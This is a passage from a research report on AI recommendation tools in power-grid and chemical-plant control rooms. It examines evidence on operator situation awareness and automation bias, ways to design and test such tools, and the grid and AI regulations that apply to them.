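The expert engineer's refusal to black out customers needlessly is reassuring, but the error was easy to catch because the advice conflicted with normal practice and the engineer had quickly learned to doubt the tool. The test gives little evidence of whether the same engineer would notice one bad recommendation from a tool that had been right for months.

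The sixth scenario is the most informative about awareness, although the researchers did not measure awareness. Using ACAT, the engineer found a solution in the trial copy of the simulator that removed every violation. On the simulated real grid, the engineer left out one step, the switching of a reactor, and was highly confident that the rest would be enough. It was not, and the system penalty rose from 0 to 79, compared with 46 in the run without ACAT. This was a level 3 error, a wrong projection of what an action would do. The researchers do not blame ACAT's advice for it. The engineer gave their own performance the highest possible rating after every scenario, including this one.

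The two measures of effort gave different results. Heart-rate variability suggested that the engineer worked harder with ACAT in three of the six scenarios analysed and less hard in one. ACAT made very little difference to scores on the workload questionnaire.

A conference paper on ACAT by Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, apparently describes the same sessions, with a single research engineer over three partial days. They found no significant difference in time or number of actions, and attributed this partly to the engineer's habit of disregarding the tool. They explained the tiny sample by the pandemic and the difficulty of getting operators away from their desks, and planned a larger study with several engineers. Finding out whether ACAT helps would take many more participants, although one was enough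 to show that bus numbers are a nuisance.

### A simulated chemical plant

The closest direct evidence on awareness comes from a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes the participants as chemical engineering master's students and some staff familiar with the process, with an average age of 25. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 of them into four equal groups with increasing support:

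1. Paper procedures, and alarms with no order of priority.
2. Paper procedures and prioritised alarms.
3. On-screen procedures and prioritised alarms.
4. The same as the third group, plus an AI tool that suggested what to do.

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared the last two groups, which differed only in whether they had the AI tool. They counted 23 people without the tool and 25 with it, slightly more than an equal split into four groups would give.

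Each participant dealt with three faults, each in a session of 15 to 18 minutes. When the automatic pressure control on a tank failed, participants had to set the flow of nitrogen by hand. When the main nitrogen supply failed, they had to switch to a backup and slow a pump while the backup started. The hardest fault was in the cooling system, which participants could not repair from the control room. They had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague went to the equipment.

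The tool combined a probability model of the plant with reinforcement learning. For the pressure fault, the model identified a failed control valve and recommended a nitrogen flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The learning agent then proposed 5.6. If that value had been outside the model's range, the tool would have shown only the range.

| Fault | First action, without → with the tool | Last step of the remedy, without → with |
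|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 → 107 seconds | 339 → 259 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 → 63 seconds | 361 → 155 seconds |
| Cooling | 190 → 117 seconds | 788 → 680 seconds |

People with the tool acted much sooner on the pressure and nitrogen faults. Based on the published averages and spreads, the gap in time to first action was about 1.7 standard deviations for the pressure fault and 2.5 for the nitrogen fault, which is very large for this kind of experiment. For the cooling fault, the differences in all the measured times could have been due to chance, and overall performance was no different.

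Mietkiewicz and colleagues graded performance mostly by how quickly people cleared the alarm. Abbas reanalysed the same experiment in a 2025 journal article and found that the consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The article reports better overall performance with the tool, but an earlier version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), reports the opposite. Both versions report that the tool made people faster, but neither is good evidence that it made the plant safer.

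The evidence that the tool lowers workload is weaker than the summary of the 2024 study suggests. The overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups. Only one of its six components, frustration, did (*p* = 0.04 on one test and 0.02 on another). If the tool had no effect and the components varied independently, at least one of the six *p*-values would still fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Heart rate was somewhat lower with the tool, but this result was borderline and came from only 31 people.

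### Did awareness fall?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured awareness with SART, the self-rating questionnaire, and SPAM, a method that uses questions asked during the work. None of the ten SART ratings differed significantly between the groups, but the SPAM score was significantly lower with the tool. The researchers suggest that people who had to follow the ordinary procedures took longer but came to understand the situation better, much as the generation effect would predict.

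This is plausible, but the two groups did not answer the same questions. Amazu and colleagues give the wording for each:

| Stage | Group without the tool | Group with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the alarm | Which of two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI system's advice about? |
| Planning | Why has this alarm gone off, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? |
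| After acting | What will now change in the plant, and why? | The same question |

According to *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the researchers also timed their questions differently, usually asking them in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes but questioning the AI group right after particular actions. They scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5 and almost certainly knew which group each person was in.

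A participant with the tool could therefore understand the plant well and still score badly by describing the suggestion vaguely. The overall SPAM score measures knowledge of the plant in one group but largely knowledge of the tool in the other, so it is not a straightforward measure of lost awareness.

The question asked after acting is a fairer test because both groups heard the same words. It appears to correspond to the score that Mietkiewicz and colleagues call "intervention", on which the AI group did significantly worse. This is some evidence that people who followed the tool were less able to explain what their action would do, which is level 3 awareness. It isn't conclusive, because the AI group may have had less time to watch the plant respond before answering. The researchers also report *p*-values for these scores without effect sizes, so even a reliable difference might be small.

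Abbas also found that participants who followed the suggestions more closely had higher SPAM scores. This is weak evidence that following the tool improves awareness, because two of the three questions were about the suggestions, so anyone who paid attention to the suggestions had an advantage.

The eye-tracking data, which don't depend on the questions, show that people with the tool looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures when a critical alarm was active. They also opened fewer of the plant's detailed displays. Abbas interprets the second result as a benefit, since the tool gave early warning and simplified the task. But opening fewer displays also meant that these people saw less of the plant, and the data can't show which effect mattered more.

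Experience may have affected how people used the tool. Abbas compared six participants in detail, too few for a general conclusion. Those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the ordinary procedures, and the least experienced relied on the AI. One of the more experienced participants ignored the tool, failed, and afterwards gave it a higher rating for trustworthiness than a participant who had followed it.

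The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice from the tool. Abbas treated the tool's proposed values as optimal and counted any departure from them as human error. That is reasonable when the experiment is designed so that the values are right, but with a faulty tool, participants who noticed the fault and departed from its values would be marked as making errors.

### How far does a chemical plant resemble a grid?

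Plant and grid operators both supervise a physical process through screens, respond to alarms, follow procedures, and depend on colleagues at the equipment. They may have only minutes to act. The plant tool, which issued one instruction at a time during a disturbance, is a reasonable stand-in for ACAT but a poor one for GridOptions, whose users compare several strategies the evening before. Comparing strategies may keep operators thinking about the grid more than following instructions would.

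Problems in the plant were easier to notice than they often are on a grid, because the faults had already happened and participants could watch the pressure fall. A grid operator often has to act while every reading is within its limit, as in the example of line C, so a loss of awareness could go unnoticed for longer than in the plant.

The biggest obstacle to applying the result is that the participants knew little about control rooms, rating their own familiarity at 2 out of 5 on average. Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that real operators might respond differently. The experiments with licensed nuclear crews give some reason to expect that experienced people would keep better track of the process. The plant sessions were also far too short to show whether people lose skills or grow complacent over months of good advice.

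### Trials in preparation

More evidence may come from AI4REALNET, the European project that also supported the GridOptions test. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which summarizes the project's work up to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for trials in electricity, rail and air traffic control. The project plans to measure operators' workload, trust and experience of using the software. Other software simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI handles them.

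The summary gives no results from operators, and the human measures it lists do not include situation awareness. The simulated failures could still help researchers study awareness. If a failure corrupts the tool's data while operators are at the controls, researchers could record which operators notice and how long they take.

| | GridOptions | ACAT | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | 2022 | 2024 |
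| Participants | 8 senior operators (3 for usability and workload) | 1 research engineer | 48 people, mostly students |
| Task | Planning the next day's switching | Solving simulated violations | Handling simulated faults |
| Comparison without the tool | None | Same person, same scenarios | Separate group |
| Performance | 90 out of 100 on task success | No clear difference | Faster, with similar consequences |
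| Workload | Lowest possible rating | Mixed | No overall difference, less frustration |
| Awareness | Not measured | Not measured | SPAM lower, SART unchanged |
| Wrong advice | None | Unplanned, and often ignored | None |

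## How can a tool be designed, introduced and tested to protect situation awareness?

GridOptions users can choose among the strategies the tool presents, but they can't direct its search for others. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) of TenneT and Delft University of Technology propose a version that lets the operator steer the search. This could help protect situation awareness because an operator has to know something about the problem to steer.

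### Dividing the work by the time available

As the moment to act approaches, forecasts become more reliable but time runs short. Koster and colleagues therefore divide the work between operator and tool differently on each timescale:

| Timescale | Forecast uncertainty | What the operator contributes | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Low | The region to search and a time limit for the calculation | One plan to carry out now |
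| Intraday | Medium | Part of the solution, with a request for the rest | Staggered plans, ready to use one after another |
| Day ahead | High | A choice of which diverging forecasts to explore | A set of plans for each scenario |

The intraday sequence goes like this:

1. The tool warns that it expects congestion later in the day.
2. The operator decides that a single plan is too risky with this forecast, and looks through the plans that the tool has already prepared.
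3. The operator notices that most of the effective plans set one substation the same way. The operator fixes that setting and asks the tool to find the best setting for a second substation.
4. The tool runs this narrower search, tests the results against single failures and recommends a plan.
5. The operator looks for the congestion that remains, fixes both substations and asks for further actions to cover the uncertainty.
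6. The tool presents results for two scenarios, and the operator adopts a set of plans.
7. The tool repeats the calculation with each new forecast and alerts the operator if the plans are no longer enough.

By the third step, the operator has compared several plans and worked out what makes them effective, which is level 2 awareness (comprehension). The operator could then probably explain the plan to a neighbouring company without looking it up. But the operator starts from plans the tool made. If the grid model contains an error like the one about line C, every plan may rely on it, and the feature the plans share could be the mistake.

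The operator contributes less in real time. After an outage, the operator checks the existing plans, asks what a second loss would do, and limits the calculation to one region and less than five minutes. The day-ahead sequence requires the most thought, because the operator compares four forecasts, picks two that predict congestion in different places, and has the tool test each scenario's remedies against the other scenario.

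Koster and colleagues based this design study on two sessions in TenneT's control room, during which operators explained their reasoning aloud. The thesis behind it, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes eight operators over two half-shifts. Two experts reviewed the mock-up, but no working operator tried it. One expert, the tool's lead engineer, questioned how much operators should have to steer the optimiser and thought it should ideally do the job alone once someone had set the constraints.

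### Should the operator answer first?

A stricter design would hide the tool's plans until the operator had named the problem and suggested a remedy. The operator would then have to look at the grid before seeing the advice, and any difference between the operator's remedy and the tool's plans would be visible.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues published an experiment on this idea in which 199 people made decisions about meals with an AI's help. They tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with ordinary explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most, so a company that chose its interface by a satisfaction survey might well reject the safer one.

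The operators at TenneT already form their own theories when they have time. In one case in the thesis, an operator saw the load on a line reach 110%, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. When it reached 120%, he tested two ways of rerouting the power, and neither was enough. He then isolated part of the grid, which removed the overload but gave up N-1 security, and arranged redispatch as a lasting remedy. While waiting for that to take effect, he found that the cause was a plant producing 70 MW after declaring it would produce nothing.

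He looked for the cause only after the overload was under control. The thesis notes that operators have no time to explore while dealing with congestion, so a compulsory question at that moment could do harm. Suppose a line can carry its present overload for 15 minutes, the switching takes six and the tool's calculation takes five. The operator then has four minutes to choose, and spending two of them typing an opinion would halve that time.

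Having the operator answer first adds no delay if they do so while the tool is calculating. This suits an optimiser that needs several minutes, but the reinforcement-learning assistant described earlier produces a recommendation in under three seconds, so a designer would have to hold it back. That delay is hard to justify in an emergency but makes much more sense when planning the next day.

Operators can use a quicker version of the check for urgent decisions. They see the recommendation but, before confirming it, enter one number, such as the flow they expect line A to carry afterwards. This takes perhaps ten seconds. The same prediction would have exposed the faulty maintenance record in the example of line C. Operators have to make the prediction themselves, because copying the tool's figure would not test their understanding.

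A tool could also use these predictions for training. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, list functions that would help operators learn at each of Endsley's levels:

- For perception, the tool searches for evidence for and against an operator's own suspicion about a critical spot, or replays an event and highlights cues the operator missed.
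- For comprehension, it marks the parts of the network where its reading of the situation differs from the operator's.
- For projection, it compares what the operator expected with what happened, and reveals whether that person tends to be too optimistic.

The list is conceptual, and AI4REALNET plans to build and evaluate such functions. The comparison of expected and actual outcomes looks the most useful, because it supplies feedback control rooms often lack. Some of the other functions record where operators look or how they decide. Operators may not want their managers to see this information, so a company would have to decide who can see it before asking anyone to use the tool.

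### Running in the background, then by permission

A new tool can first be tested by shadow running, in which it runs on live data with its advice hidden from the people on shift. Engineers then compare the advice with what the operators did. The main argument for shadow running is that good results on old data may not last. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that a model can do well offline and become unreliable once the live grid no longer matches its training data.

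Shadow running would have a fair chance of catching the wrong record for line C without anyone being harmed. The tool would repeatedly recommend closing the line, the operators would never do it, and an engineer would eventually ask why.

This testing takes time, though. A tool that makes five recommendations a shift, with three shifts a day, takes about 67 days to make 1,000. If it is right 99% of the time, engineers will have seen about ten errors by then, all from one or two seasons. They also have to simulate what would have happened if the operators had followed the advice, possibly with the same faulty grid model.

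Operators don't see the tool's advice during shadow running, so a company can't use this stage to learn how the advice would affect them. But it is the last good opportunity to measure their awareness without the tool, because a year later the company may struggle to find operators who still work that way.

A company introducing a tool must also decide when to let operators see its advice. Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026), in a paper for CIGRE, an international association for power-grid engineering, propose a process with three stages: specifying requirements, developing the AI offline, and running it online under supervision. The tool must meet criteria at the end of one stage before it enters the next. Their case study is of an AI that chooses protection settings, which determine when equipment disconnects automatically. That is a different job from advising a person, so a company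 using the process for a recommendation tool would need to add criteria about the operators.

Such a company might begin supervised operation with next-day switching, when there is time to check everything, and allow real-time advice only after operators had caught most of the planted errors in a simulator. It should also be able to withdraw permission, because a new version of the tool or a large change to the grid can make earlier results out of date. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* likewise calls for controls on retraining and for monitoring that detects when live data drift away from the data used to train the model.

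Air traffic control offers two models for staged permission. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents with the simulator curriculum that trainee controllers have to pass, and expert instructors help judge the results. A regulator certified that curriculum for people, so the AI's developers can't choose an easy test. Grid companies could adapt their own operator training to test AI tools in a similar way. However, the method tests how well the AI controls traffic, so an agent could pass even if the person supervising it lost track of the aircraft.

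The other example, CODA, does involve controllers. This project on automation that adapts to a controller's predicted mental state moved from a workshop to a small simulation and then to an exercise with people in the loop. It reports lower workload, stress and fatigue, and positive feedback from controllers about their situation awareness. That feedback is opinion, with the same weakness as any self-rating. The work raised the system only from technology readiness level 1 to level 2, one level below ACAT in its pilot.

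### Drills and days without the tool

Telling operators that a tool can fail is probably not enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes an experiment in which some people saw a decision aid fail during training, and others only heard that it might. Those who had seen it fail later checked its advice more thoroughly, although they still didn't check everything. This supports drills in which the tool is wrong. However, the participants were not grid operators, and the effect of seeing one failure may wear off after months of good advice.

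A drill should include failures that are hard to see, such as a screen that looks normal but still displays the morning's advice because the data stopped arriving at noon. Operators could also practise with a wrong maintenance record or a neighbour's limit that is out of date, the mistake behind the 2006 blackout. These drills would train them to telephone people who have information from outside the tool.

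Too many such drills could teach operators to distrust good advice. The engineer who tested ACAT soon learned to ignore it. Instructors should therefore count how often operators reject correct recommendations as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

Operators also need practice in working without any advice. The best comparison is with airline pilots, who fly mostly on automation. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments.

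Grid operators do little by hand that corresponds to flying, and nearly all of their skill is of the kind the pilots had trouble with. A grid company might therefore expect its operators' skills to fade sooner than pilots' do, though the comparison is loose and the study doesn't establish how much practice prevents the loss.

Practising without the tool on a live grid can cost money, because an operator may miss a switching option and pay for redispatch. A company can avoid most of that cost by having each GridOptions user write a plan for the next day before opening the tool, one evening a month. The user would then compare that plan with the tool's recommendations and carry out the better option. Recruits need more than this because they have no earlier skill to preserve. They could spend their first months solving problems in a simulator before they see any recommendations.

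### A trial that could detect the harm

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) acknowledges that tests with real participants are slow and expensive. It proposes reserving them for systems close to deployment and using cheaper substitutes while developers are still changing the design. A tool about to enter a control room is close enough to deployment to warrant tests with real participants.

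Suppose eight operators take part, as many as use GridOptions. Each works several simulated shifts with the tool and several without it. Half start with the tool and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The two sets of shifts contain different problems of similar difficulty, because the ACAT engineer could remember solutions from earlier attempts. Nobody plants errors on the live grid. The trial has three parts:

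1. **Awareness.** Researchers freeze the simulation three times in each condition and ask 12 SAGAT questions each time, four per level. Both conditions get the same kinds of questions about the grid, which the chemical plant experiment did not manage. Questions about the tool get a separate score.
2. **Wrong advice.** Each operator receives four wrong recommendations at unpredictable moments. An operator catches one by refusing or correcting it while there is still time to act. Researchers also set the same grid problems in the unaided shifts, to find out how often operators choose an unsafe action on their own.
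3. **Withdrawal.** The tool stops in the middle of a developing problem, once with a blank screen and once with old advice still displayed. Researchers time how long operators take to notice and how long they then take to find a remedy. They compare this with operators who face the same problem and have had no tool all day.

With eight operators, the awareness test can detect only fairly large losses. Each operator answers 12 questions per level in each condition. If operators have about a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the average score would have to change by about 1.7 questions, or 14 percentage points, to be distinguishable from chance variation. With 20 operators, a change of nine percentage points would be enough.

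The wrong-advice test has a similar problem. Suppose operators miss 10% of wrong recommendations. The chance that they catch one is 0.9, and the chance that they catch 29 in a row is

*0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047*

If researchers run 29 independent trials and see no misses, they can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. Twenty-eight trials are just too few, because with a miss rate of 10% there would still be a 5.2% chance of seeing no misses. If they see one miss, they need 46 trials to support the same claim. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, they would need 299 trials without a miss.

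Eight operators with four trials each give 32, which looks sufficient. But trials by the same person are not independent. Some operators are more careful than others, and anyone who catches one planted error will look harder for the next. A common approximation is

*effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per operator − 1) × r)*

where *r* is how closely one person's results resemble each other, from 0 (no more than anyone else's) to 1 (always the same).

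| *r* | Effective trials | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 21% |
| 1 | 8 | 31% |

If *r* is 0.2, the company needs either 12 operators with four trials each or the same eight operators with 11 trials each to get below 10%. Adding operators is better, because an eleventh planted error would surprise few people. Differences in how careful operators are matter less if the company only wants to know about these eight people, not future recruits, but the operators would still grow more suspicious over repeated trials.

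Realistic tests also take a long time. If the real tool is wrong once in 20 recommendations, an operator must see 80 to meet four errors, which takes 16 simulated shifts at five recommendations a shift. Researchers could fit four errors into 20 recommendations and finish in four shifts, but the operators would soon learn to expect bad advice. They would then probably catch more errors than they do at work, making both them and the tool look better than they are.

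Even a successful test would leave some risk. If a tool gives bad advice once every four shifts, like the less accurate one in the earlier count, and operators miss 10% of it, one error gets through about every 40 shifts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many unsafe actions the same operators choose without the tool, and on what kinds of error the researchers planted. If operators caught 32 needless proposals to black out customers, that would be little evidence that they could spot one wrong maintenance record.

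### Breadth or repetition

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out a much broader test plan, with 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios and two validation campaigns. According to CORDIS, the protocol assesses technical performance, the ability to handle larger networks, robustness, safety, and the balance between AI and human. The project also measures how well a system recovers after simulated attacks and failures.

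That breadth helps show whether the AI works under many conditions, which the trial with eight operators can't do. It is less suited to finding rare human errors, because 32 wrong-advice trials spread over 12 scenarios would leave fewer than three per scenario. And if researchers compared all 62 indicators with and without the AI at the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant even if the AI made no difference. The company or project running a trial should therefore choose, before the trial starts, the few results it will use to judge the AI.

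AI4REALNET is developing a module that estimates an operator's stress and cognitive performance from an electrocardiogram. It might detect that an operator is struggling after the tool stops, but not that a calm operator has misunderstood the state of the grid. Researchers who already have operators at a simulator and a way to corrupt the tool's data could check for this by adding SAGAT questions, which take about two minutes each time the simulation is frozen.

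## What do grid and AI rules require of operators and their tools?

North American and European rules require grid companies to monitor the grid, test it against failures and train their operators. As of December 2026, none of the main rules requires companies to measure what their operators understand. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it mentions automation bias, but its duties for high-risk grid tools don't apply until 2 December 2027.

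### Reliability standards in North America

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada, and regulators can fine companies that break them. Several of the standards address failures in the 2003 blackout.

| Subject | What the company must do | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Ensure an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes, both as it is and as it would be after a failure | TOP-001 |
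| Data quality | Judge the quality of real-time data, show it to operators and deal with bad data | TOP-010 |
| Alarm failure | Run a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails | TOP-010 |
| Authority | Let operators decide on planned maintenance of their own monitoring equipment | TOP-001 |
| Certification | Staff the desks with people who hold a valid NERC certificate | PER-003 |
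| Training | List its real-time tasks, train operators for them and verify that each person can do them | PER-005 |
| Spoken instructions | Have the receiver repeat an instruction and the sender confirm it | COM-002 |

The alarm rule addresses the problem that misled FirstEnergy's operators, but it covers the alarm processor, and a recommendation tool is separate software. If the tool lost its data and its panel went blank, the company probably wouldn't break this rule by failing to tell its operators, unless it also used the tool for its alarms.

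The assessment rule leaves a similar gap, because the company meets the 30-minute requirement once the assessment has run, whether or not an operator has looked at the result. Software normally does the assessment, and NERC's definition lets an outside service provide it. The company must also act on any exceeded limit the assessment finds, so ignoring a warning could still lead to a violation, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

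Two of these standards come close to testing awareness. Under PER-005, a company that adds or changes a real-time task has six months to verify that its operators can do it. A company could treat a new recommendation tool as such a change and include SAGAT questions in the check, but the standard doesn't require this. The repeat-back in COM-002 tests one narrow part of awareness during live work, because a person who repeats an instruction correctly has at least taken in which switch to move. Operators don't have to repeat anything back to software. Having them enter the expected flow before they confirm a recommendation would be a rough equivalent.

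### What NERC and the federal regulator have published on AI

NERC has so far issued advice on AI but no binding requirements for recommendation tools. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to a US Department of Energy request, focus on AI's potential benefits for reliability. A 2024 NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is also only guidance.

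The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, has looked at AI mainly as a security matter. On 13 October 2026 its staff published a report on lessons from audits of the cybersecurity standards. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, the staff found growing use of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot inside protected networks, and linked this to the rules on who may access what. The staff report did not create a new standard.

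Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells compliance services, argues that companies approve a tool on the assumption that it will stay roughly the same until the next review, but vendors add features and replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. An operator's understanding of the tool, built up over months, could suddenly become outdated without anyone in the control room knowing.

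### When a grid tool is high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a grid recommendation tool is one depends on three questions:

1. **Is it an AI system?** The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. ACAT and the reinforcement-learning assistant, which both use neural networks, clearly qualify. GridOptions is less certain, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some software that only improves established methods of mathematical optimisation.
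2. **Is it a safety component?** The Act lists AI meant to serve as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Such a component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. The preamble is narrower and describes systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety, and that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function.
3. **Does an exemption apply?** A listed system escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A tool like Genie, which summarises outage requests, might qualify. A tool that proposes remedial actions would struggle to, since its purpose is to influence the decision.

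Most of the doubt is about the word "directly". A company could argue that its tool protects nothing directly, because an operator decides on every action. A regulator could answer that bad advice can still overload a line if the operator follows it. The regulator's argument seems stronger for a tool that proposes ways to clear an overload within minutes. It is easier to argue that a tool used the evening before to find cheaper redispatch falls outside the category, at least if operators run a full security check afterwards.

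EU legislators postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A tool already in service by then comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although tools meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A company that installs a tool in mid-2027 might therefore use it for years without meeting these duties. A company that builds a high-risk tool for its own control room, as TenneT built GridOptions, would have both the maker's and the user's duties.

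### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In proportion to the risk, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias
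- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system safely

The Act names automation bias as a particular concern for systems that give people recommendations, as these tools do. Under Article 26, the company using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties could rule out some bad designs, such as a screen that shows an instruction and a confirm button but no supporting evidence, which would make the output hard to interpret correctly. The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because a company might try to meet it with a warning on a training slide. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that such a warning probably reduces the bias less than a drill in which the tool fails.

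Article 14 also concerns knowledge of the AI more than knowledge of the grid, and an operator can have one without the other.

### Duties under Europe's grid rules

The EU's 2017 rulebook for transmission grids requires each transmission system operator to run contingency analysis and to keep its monitoring, state estimation and security analysis tools available, reliable and redundant. It must also have a plan for continuing to work if it loses critical tools. The rulebook doesn't mention recommendation tools, but it would make sense to include one in the plan if operators came to depend on it.

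Operators need a certificate to work unsupervised in a European control room. Their company awards it after a formal assessment by examination, practical test or both, and it is valid for at most five years. Part of the training must take place in a simulated control room. These requirements concern lasting competence, and therefore mainly the operator's mental model, rather than awareness of the grid on a given day.

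### Approval without understanding

Suppose the operator of the two-line grid confirms the recommended 100 MW shift without knowing what it is for. The operator holds a valid certificate, contingency analysis ran on time, and the shift made the grid N-1 secure. The company has still met both the North American standards and the European grid rules on all these points.

The AI Act would be harder to satisfy, mostly because of what it requires before an operator approves anything. The maker has to make it possible for the operator to understand the tool. If the tool showed its evidence, and the company had chosen a trained operator with the authority to refuse, this one careless approval would probably not break the Act. If managers did nothing despite knowing that their operators confirmed everything within seconds, a regulator would have a much stronger case that oversight was ineffective.

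So an operator can satisfy the rules by formally approving an action without understanding it. Approval may still be worth having, because an operator can know something missing from the database, such as a neighbour's plans or a crew working on a line. The engineer who tested ACAT repeatedly refused to cut off customers needlessly. Approval also gives someone a chance to stop an action, and people who will have to answer for a decision have a reason to check it.

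The opposing view is that approval mainly decides who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The human takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control, and this protects the technology's reputation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make flawed software look acceptable. His cases were government decisions about people, and grid operators have better ways to test advice, including simulators and meters.

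Which view is right depends on whether operators refuse bad advice more often than good. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and an operator refuses 2% of them at random. On average, that operator stops about 20 good recommendations and 0.2 bad ones. Requiring approval then gives almost no protection, even though the records show that the operator sometimes refuses. An operator who refuses eight of the ten bad recommendations and few of the good ones is a safeguard. The rules treat these two operators alike, and only a test with planted errors could distinguish them.

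Requiring companies to measure operators' situation awareness might help, but it could also expose operators to more blame. If regulators could use low scores against individuals, operators would have good reason to resist the tests, and after an accident a prosecutor could cite an old score as proof of negligence. It would be safer to require companies to test the operator and tool together, and to hold the company responsible for the result.

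### Can anyone reconstruct the advice afterwards?

The operator is most likely to be blamed when the only surviving record is the confirmation. In the line C example, the log might show that the tool recommended closing the line and the operator agreed. Without the grid model from that moment, investigators could not see that the tool had listed the line as available.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies using them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law is getting better at assigning responsibility than at securing evidence, because the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the records it needs. This would be a bigger problem with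 a vendor's tool than with one a grid company built itself.

Running the software again may not reproduce its original output. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, argues that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce because models can give different outputs each time and depend on data, configurations and policies. The difficulty varies a lot among grid tools. Anyone with the saved model and forecast can repeat a power-flow calculation. GridOptions draws sets of weights at random, so repeating its search exactly would also require the random numbers. A language-model assistant is the hardest to reproduce, particularly if the vendor has since replaced the model.

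American utilities may be poorly prepared for this. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it, or why. This is one person's judgement about utilities' use of AI in general, so it doesn't establish how good the records are in transmission control rooms.

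New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI on 17 September 2026. Walton (2026) describes it as an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Its concerns include invented answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that utilities must file twice a year and state what kind of model they use.

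The commission's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes recommendations towards objectives set by people. It could well cover an optimiser like GridOptions, whose status under the EU's definition is doubtful. Most uses reported so far are in outage prediction, inspection, customer service and drone image analysis. An inventory would show the commission that a control room has a recommendation tool, but not what the tool recommended at a given time or what the operator knew about it.

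For that, a company would have to keep more than the inventory. Some of the entries below follow Ampyx Cyber's list of records to keep when an AI tool changes, and the others are what the line C case would need:

| Record | What it could reveal about line C |
|---|---|
| Grid model, forecast and time of the data | The tool listed the line as available |
| Model version, settings and validation results | Whether a recent update had changed the advice |
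| Recommendation and evidence on the screen | The operator saw a prediction of 200 MW on each line |
| Approver, time of approval and any exception to the usual process | How long the operator had the advice before accepting it |
| The operator's own prediction, if the tool asked for one | Whether the operator expected the flows on A and B to fall |
| Meter readings afterwards | The flows on A and B did not change |

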